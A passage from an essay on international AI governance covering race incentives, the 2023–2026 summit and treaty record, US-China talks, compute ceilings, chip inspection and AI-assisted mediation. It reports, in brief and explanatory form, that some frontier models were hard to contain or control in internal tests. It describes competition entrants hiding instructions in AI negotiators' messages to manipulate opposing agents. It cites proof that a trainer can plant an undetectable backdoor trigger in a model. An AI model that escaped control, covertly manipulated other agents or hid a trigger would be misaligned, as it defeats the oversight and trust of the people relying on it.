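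This argument is much better than the one from the Moon landing because it gives a way for technical success to change what the parties want. Its weakest step is the first. People can safely use an untrustworthy AI when they can check its answers, as researchers can check a predicted protein shape. But they cannot easily check a claim that a new system will behave well in circumstances nobody has seen, so they would have to trust the AI that made the claim.

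Companies would still be tempted to skip a technical solution that added six months to a project or made the finished system much less capable. In Barrett's model of treaties, a modest fall in the cost of cooperating could even reduce the number of countries that took part.

Even a free and perfect solution to the alignment problem would only make an AI system do what its developers or users intend, and some of them intend harm. It would give more reliable tools to a dictator's police and to a criminal who got hold of a model without safeguards. The AI itself would pose no danger, but people would still have to decide who may use it and for what.

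Solving the problem of controlling AI could also speed up the race, because fear of losing control is one of the few reasons that both an American and a Chinese leader might have to slow down. In the race model, when e is 1 and the winner's AI works perfectly, the losing team still scores 0, the same as in a disaster. Each side would therefore have strong reasons to want to get the AI first, and the winner would have no need to share it.

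Greater wealth would make compensation easier to afford, but the winners would still have to agree to pay it. In 1972, Congress could have afforded to guarantee an income to poor families with children but chose not to.

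## Efforts to reach agreement on AI

Governments have met regularly since 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI, but no international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a company or government may build. The table lists the main results so far.

| Date | Result | Who took part | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No |
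| May 2024 | Seoul safety commitments | 16 AI companies | No |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | First signers included the US, Britain and the EU | Only countries that ratify it, once five have done so |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 countries, but not the US or Britain | No |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | The panel has to report; countries need not act on its reports |
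| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents, and a dialogue | US and China | No published duty beyond talking |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military AI | US and China | No |

At Bletchley Park in England, delegates agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes. Chesterman (2026) recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* that by 2025 both governments had renamed them, and that year's summit in Paris was about "AI action" instead of safety. Many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show.

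The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised more than the governments did. Each would publish a safety plan, decide what level of risk was intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company sets its own limit, judges for itself whether it has exceeded that limit, and faces no penalty for changing it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, wrote the only treaty in the table. Countries that ratify it must make sure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they address private companies' use of AI. The treaty does not cover national defense and lets countries exempt national security, so it would do little to slow a race between companies or armies.

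The UN panel has 40 experts, who may describe policies but not recommend them. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that at the UN's 2024 summit there was no support for a large new institution and no money for one.

The European Union has gone further because it can already make laws. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide sales. Like Germany's solar subsidies, the law did not need American or Chinese consent, but it gives the EU little control over models that companies do not offer in Europe.

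### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

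When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government announced it in almost the same words but kept the term "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). It is unclear which incidents would call for a warning (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also have not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

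A warning channel is one of the easier things for rivals to agree on. Both governments would suffer if one mistook the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack, and neither gives up much by answering a call. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also said the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

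Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Generals seldom want to give up command, so keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. It is also nearly impossible to check, because satellites cannot show whether a person or a program ordered an attack.

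The two governments were much less willing to limit the competition itself. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that day that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

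### Comparing AI with weapons and the climate

Many proposals for an AI treaty draw on nuclear history. In 2025 Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that do so. She argued that the comparison is useful even though the technologies differ, because scholars can learn from failed plans and policymakers may take radical proposals with a precedent more seriously. These are good reasons to study the Baruch Plan, but a proposal with a nuclear precedent can still fail.

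Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares the two records and is pessimistic. He lists five conditions that make cooperation fail:

1. There are several independent parties.
2. Each chooses between two actions, one of which harms the others.
3. Each does better by taking the harmful action, whatever the others do.
4. All would do better if nobody took it.
5. Enforcement is difficult.

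The private road with ten households meets all five conditions. Dasdan scored several problems on how strongly they meet the conditions, and the governance of transformative AI came out the worst of them, including climate change and nuclear weapons. He also judged AI less favorable for agreement, on most of eight dimensions, than the successful cases of nuclear, biological and chemical arms control.

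AI would compare badly partly because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, while a missile is large and hard to move unseen. AI is also worth a great deal to civilians, so governments cannot simply ban it as they banned nerve gas. The scores are Dasdan's own judgments, though, and he calls the index heuristic. His example of the pressure to compete is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides quickly built and used more drones despite international talks on such weapons. But countries at war have much less reason to hold back than countries that trade with each other.

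The weakest step is the third condition, that each party always does better by racing. Dasdan had his proofs checked by computer, so the conclusion follows if that condition holds. Whether it holds for AI depends on how dangerous the parties think racing is. As he notes, the political scientist Robert Jervis described arms races in which each state would hold back if it expected the others to.

A made-up example shows how fear of disaster could change a country's choice. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race. A country that races alone gains 10, and one that holds back while the other races loses 5. In a disaster, each country would lose 100, whoever caused it. The table gives one country's expected gain or loss.

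| Risk of disaster | If the other country | Expected result of holding back | Expected result of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% if one races, 8% if both do | holds back | 0 | 5 |
| | races | −10 | −8 |
| 15% if one races, 18% if both do | holds back | 0 | −5 |
| | races | −20 | −18 |

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and expect a payoff of −8. At the higher risk, each prefers to hold back if the other does. The United States would hold back if it thought there was more than a two-in-seven chance that China would too, so even imperfect inspections could give it enough assurance.

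An agreement on AI works only if both governments are afraid. If Chinese officials put the risk at 5 percent, they will race, and American officials who believe the risk is 15 percent will race as well. Nobody can measure the risk, and a government that wants to race can find an expert with a low estimate.

In his review of Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of the word "we". He objects that explaining why "we" need global rules does not explain why the governments and companies with power would create them. A few private companies decide what to build and when to release it, while governments control markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. He thinks major change in international institutions requires a crisis, as the founding of the United Nations required the Second World War.

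His account includes one exception, the Montreal Protocol, although the discovery of the thinning ozone over Antarctica was a crisis of a sort. He also mentions in a footnote that worries about cybersecurity were starting to change attitudes in mid-2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. The American and Chinese governments set up their incident channel a few months later. This is some evidence that fear can lead governments to act before a catastrophe, though so far they have only taken measures that demanded little of them.

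AI may be easier to govern than the climate because power over it is concentrated. Nearly 200 governments negotiate about the climate, but only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train the most advanced models. In Barrett's model of treaties, two countries can always sustain full cooperation.

But that result assumes that a country that cheats this year will still need the other's cooperation next year. A country that gained a decisive lead in AI might never have to face the punishment. Smaller developers would also matter more over time, as the computing needed to build a given model became cheaper.

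The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a more encouraging precedent than the ban on biological weapons. International inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, so companies can accept foreign inspectors without losing all their trade secrets. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria had hidden part of its arsenal. But chemical weapons were never decisive against troops with masks and protective suits, and governments may value advanced AI far more.

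### Does fear lead to restraint?

Fear of nuclear war produced some restraint. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to war. The year after the crisis, he and Khrushchev agreed on a direct communications line and a partial test ban, but both countries kept building nuclear weapons.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that their strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

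Sources who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the report doesn't show how common these fears are. But senior people have voiced similar concerns in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

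The companies have shown some restraint. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back even at a cost. But a company gives up less by delaying a release than by stopping training, because it can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

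In March 2023 thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. None of the leading companies paused.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The new policy allowed a delay if the company believed it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In the race model, too, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is large.

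Some executives who ask for industry-wide limits while continuing to build may sincerely want to stop if everyone else does. Others may expect no limit and want credit for asking. Both would make the same public statement, so the statement is weak evidence of what an executive would do if a government offered a binding limit. Accepting inspectors before the law required it would be stronger evidence.

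### What a limit would contain and how it could end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement in which the NATO countries and China set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. AI would keep improving under the ceiling, because developers would find better data and methods. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer working at the ceiling could after two years match a system that would have taken eight times as much computing at the start. Governments that wanted to hold AI at one level would have to keep agreeing on lower ceilings.

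Finke focuses on how such an agreement would end. AI could bring large benefits, so governments might refuse to sign unless they could see a way to lift the limit. None of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with how a single dissatisfied country could leave.

He suggests four tests for a rule on raising the ceiling. Most important is accuracy, meaning that the ceiling should rise only when AI has really become safer. The rule should also leave each government some freedom to change its mind, make it obvious when the condition has been met, and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict, as the main options show:

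- A fixed end date is clear to everyone, but developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend the time preparing for a race.
- A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough. Governments might not accept its judgment, since one may worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI.
- Governments could list research problems that scientists must solve first, as mathematicians list prize problems. Solutions would be easier to recognize, but the list might leave out whatever turned out to matter most.

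Finke recommends starting with a fixed period in which a new organization would work out the conditions for going further. Any country could leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long, so the others would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

Four months may be too short if a member leaves, because it could prepare in secret before giving notice. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so even a brief period of secret work could matter. He also assumes, as the pessimistic case, that members cannot shut down one another's data centers. The main penalty for breaking the agreement would then be a damaged reputation, which might not deter a member that could gain a decisive lead.

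### Checking chips and data centers

Computing power is an attractive target for limits because inspectors can calculate it. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

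The supply of AI chips depends on so few companies that it could be monitored. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. The largest data centers also need huge buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which satellites can see as easily as missile silos.

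Governments don't have a reliable register of the chips companies have already sold, and smugglers have moved some into China. The supply of chips may not stay narrow. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they can legally buy as China tries to build its own supply chain, though he thought China was many years behind. American chip restrictions give China a reason to build that supply chain faster.

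Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and developers would have to show training records that matched the fingerprints.

Inspectors could check a small sample of a developer's chips. If the developer uses 1 percent of its chips for a banned project, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those used for the project. If it uses only 0.1 percent, the chance is 26 percent. Sampling cannot detect a banned project that runs on chips the inspectors do not know about.

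No two rival governments have yet used a system like this on each other. Engineers would have to stop owners from tampering with the chips and inspectors from stealing the models. Training is also getting harder to recognize, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. A developer could also spread training across several smaller sites.

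Engineers can work on all of these problems, and a dedicated program could probably solve some of them within a few years. Success would make it possible to verify a limit, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to want one.

### Could AI help people agree?

Several experiments have tested whether AI can help people reach agreement or judge what is likely to happen. They used weaker models than today's, so their results probably understate how much AI can help.

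In 2024 a Google DeepMind team published a study with 5,734 participants in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on disputed questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. An AI model drafted a statement for the group, the members criticized it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The groups had no territory, money or weapons at stake, so the study is more relevant to misunderstanding than to conflicting interests.

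Another DeepMind experiment, published in 2022, was about free riding and how to divide shared money. Players started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a fund, which grew and was then paid out. An AI system learned from many games how to divide the fund. It gave more to players who had contributed a large share of their money and little to free riders. When players voted, most preferred its rule to rules designed by people. But the experimenters controlled the fund, so they could enforce the result. Households on a private road could use the same system to divide a bill fairly, and any of them could still refuse to pay.

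Better forecasts might help governments that disagree about the risks. In a 2024 study of 991 people led by Philipp Schoenegger, those who could consult an advanced AI assistant made forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those with a weaker one. An assistant told to be overconfident also helped. If American and Chinese officials trusted the same forecasts, their estimates of the danger might converge, which in the example above could lead both to hold back. But forecasts are hardest to test for events that have never happened, such as the disaster these officials would be trying to predict.

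AI agents can also bargain for people. In a competition that MIT researchers reported on in 2025, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones tended to claim a larger share. Some entrants hid instructions in their agents' messages to manipulate opposing agents. Governments would have as much incentive to use AI to get better terms as to reach agreement.

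Even a more intelligent mediator would face a deeper difficulty. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own price limit, no mediator can generally arrange every worthwhile deal without outside money, because each side gains by misstating its limit. If each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, a deal would benefit both sides half the time. The best possible mediator can arrange one only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, which happens 28 percent of the time.

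The lost deals are the least valuable, so the two sides still get 84 percent of the possible gains, which is a good reason to use a mediator. An AI that could work out each side's limit from other evidence might do even better, but governments that could gain by bluffing would try to prevent that.

Both governments would have to trust an AI inspector that reported only whether a laboratory had broken the rules. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no practical test of the model's answers will find. The two governments could reduce this risk by building the inspector together, or by each training its own and comparing the results, but they would first have to agree to let an inspector in.
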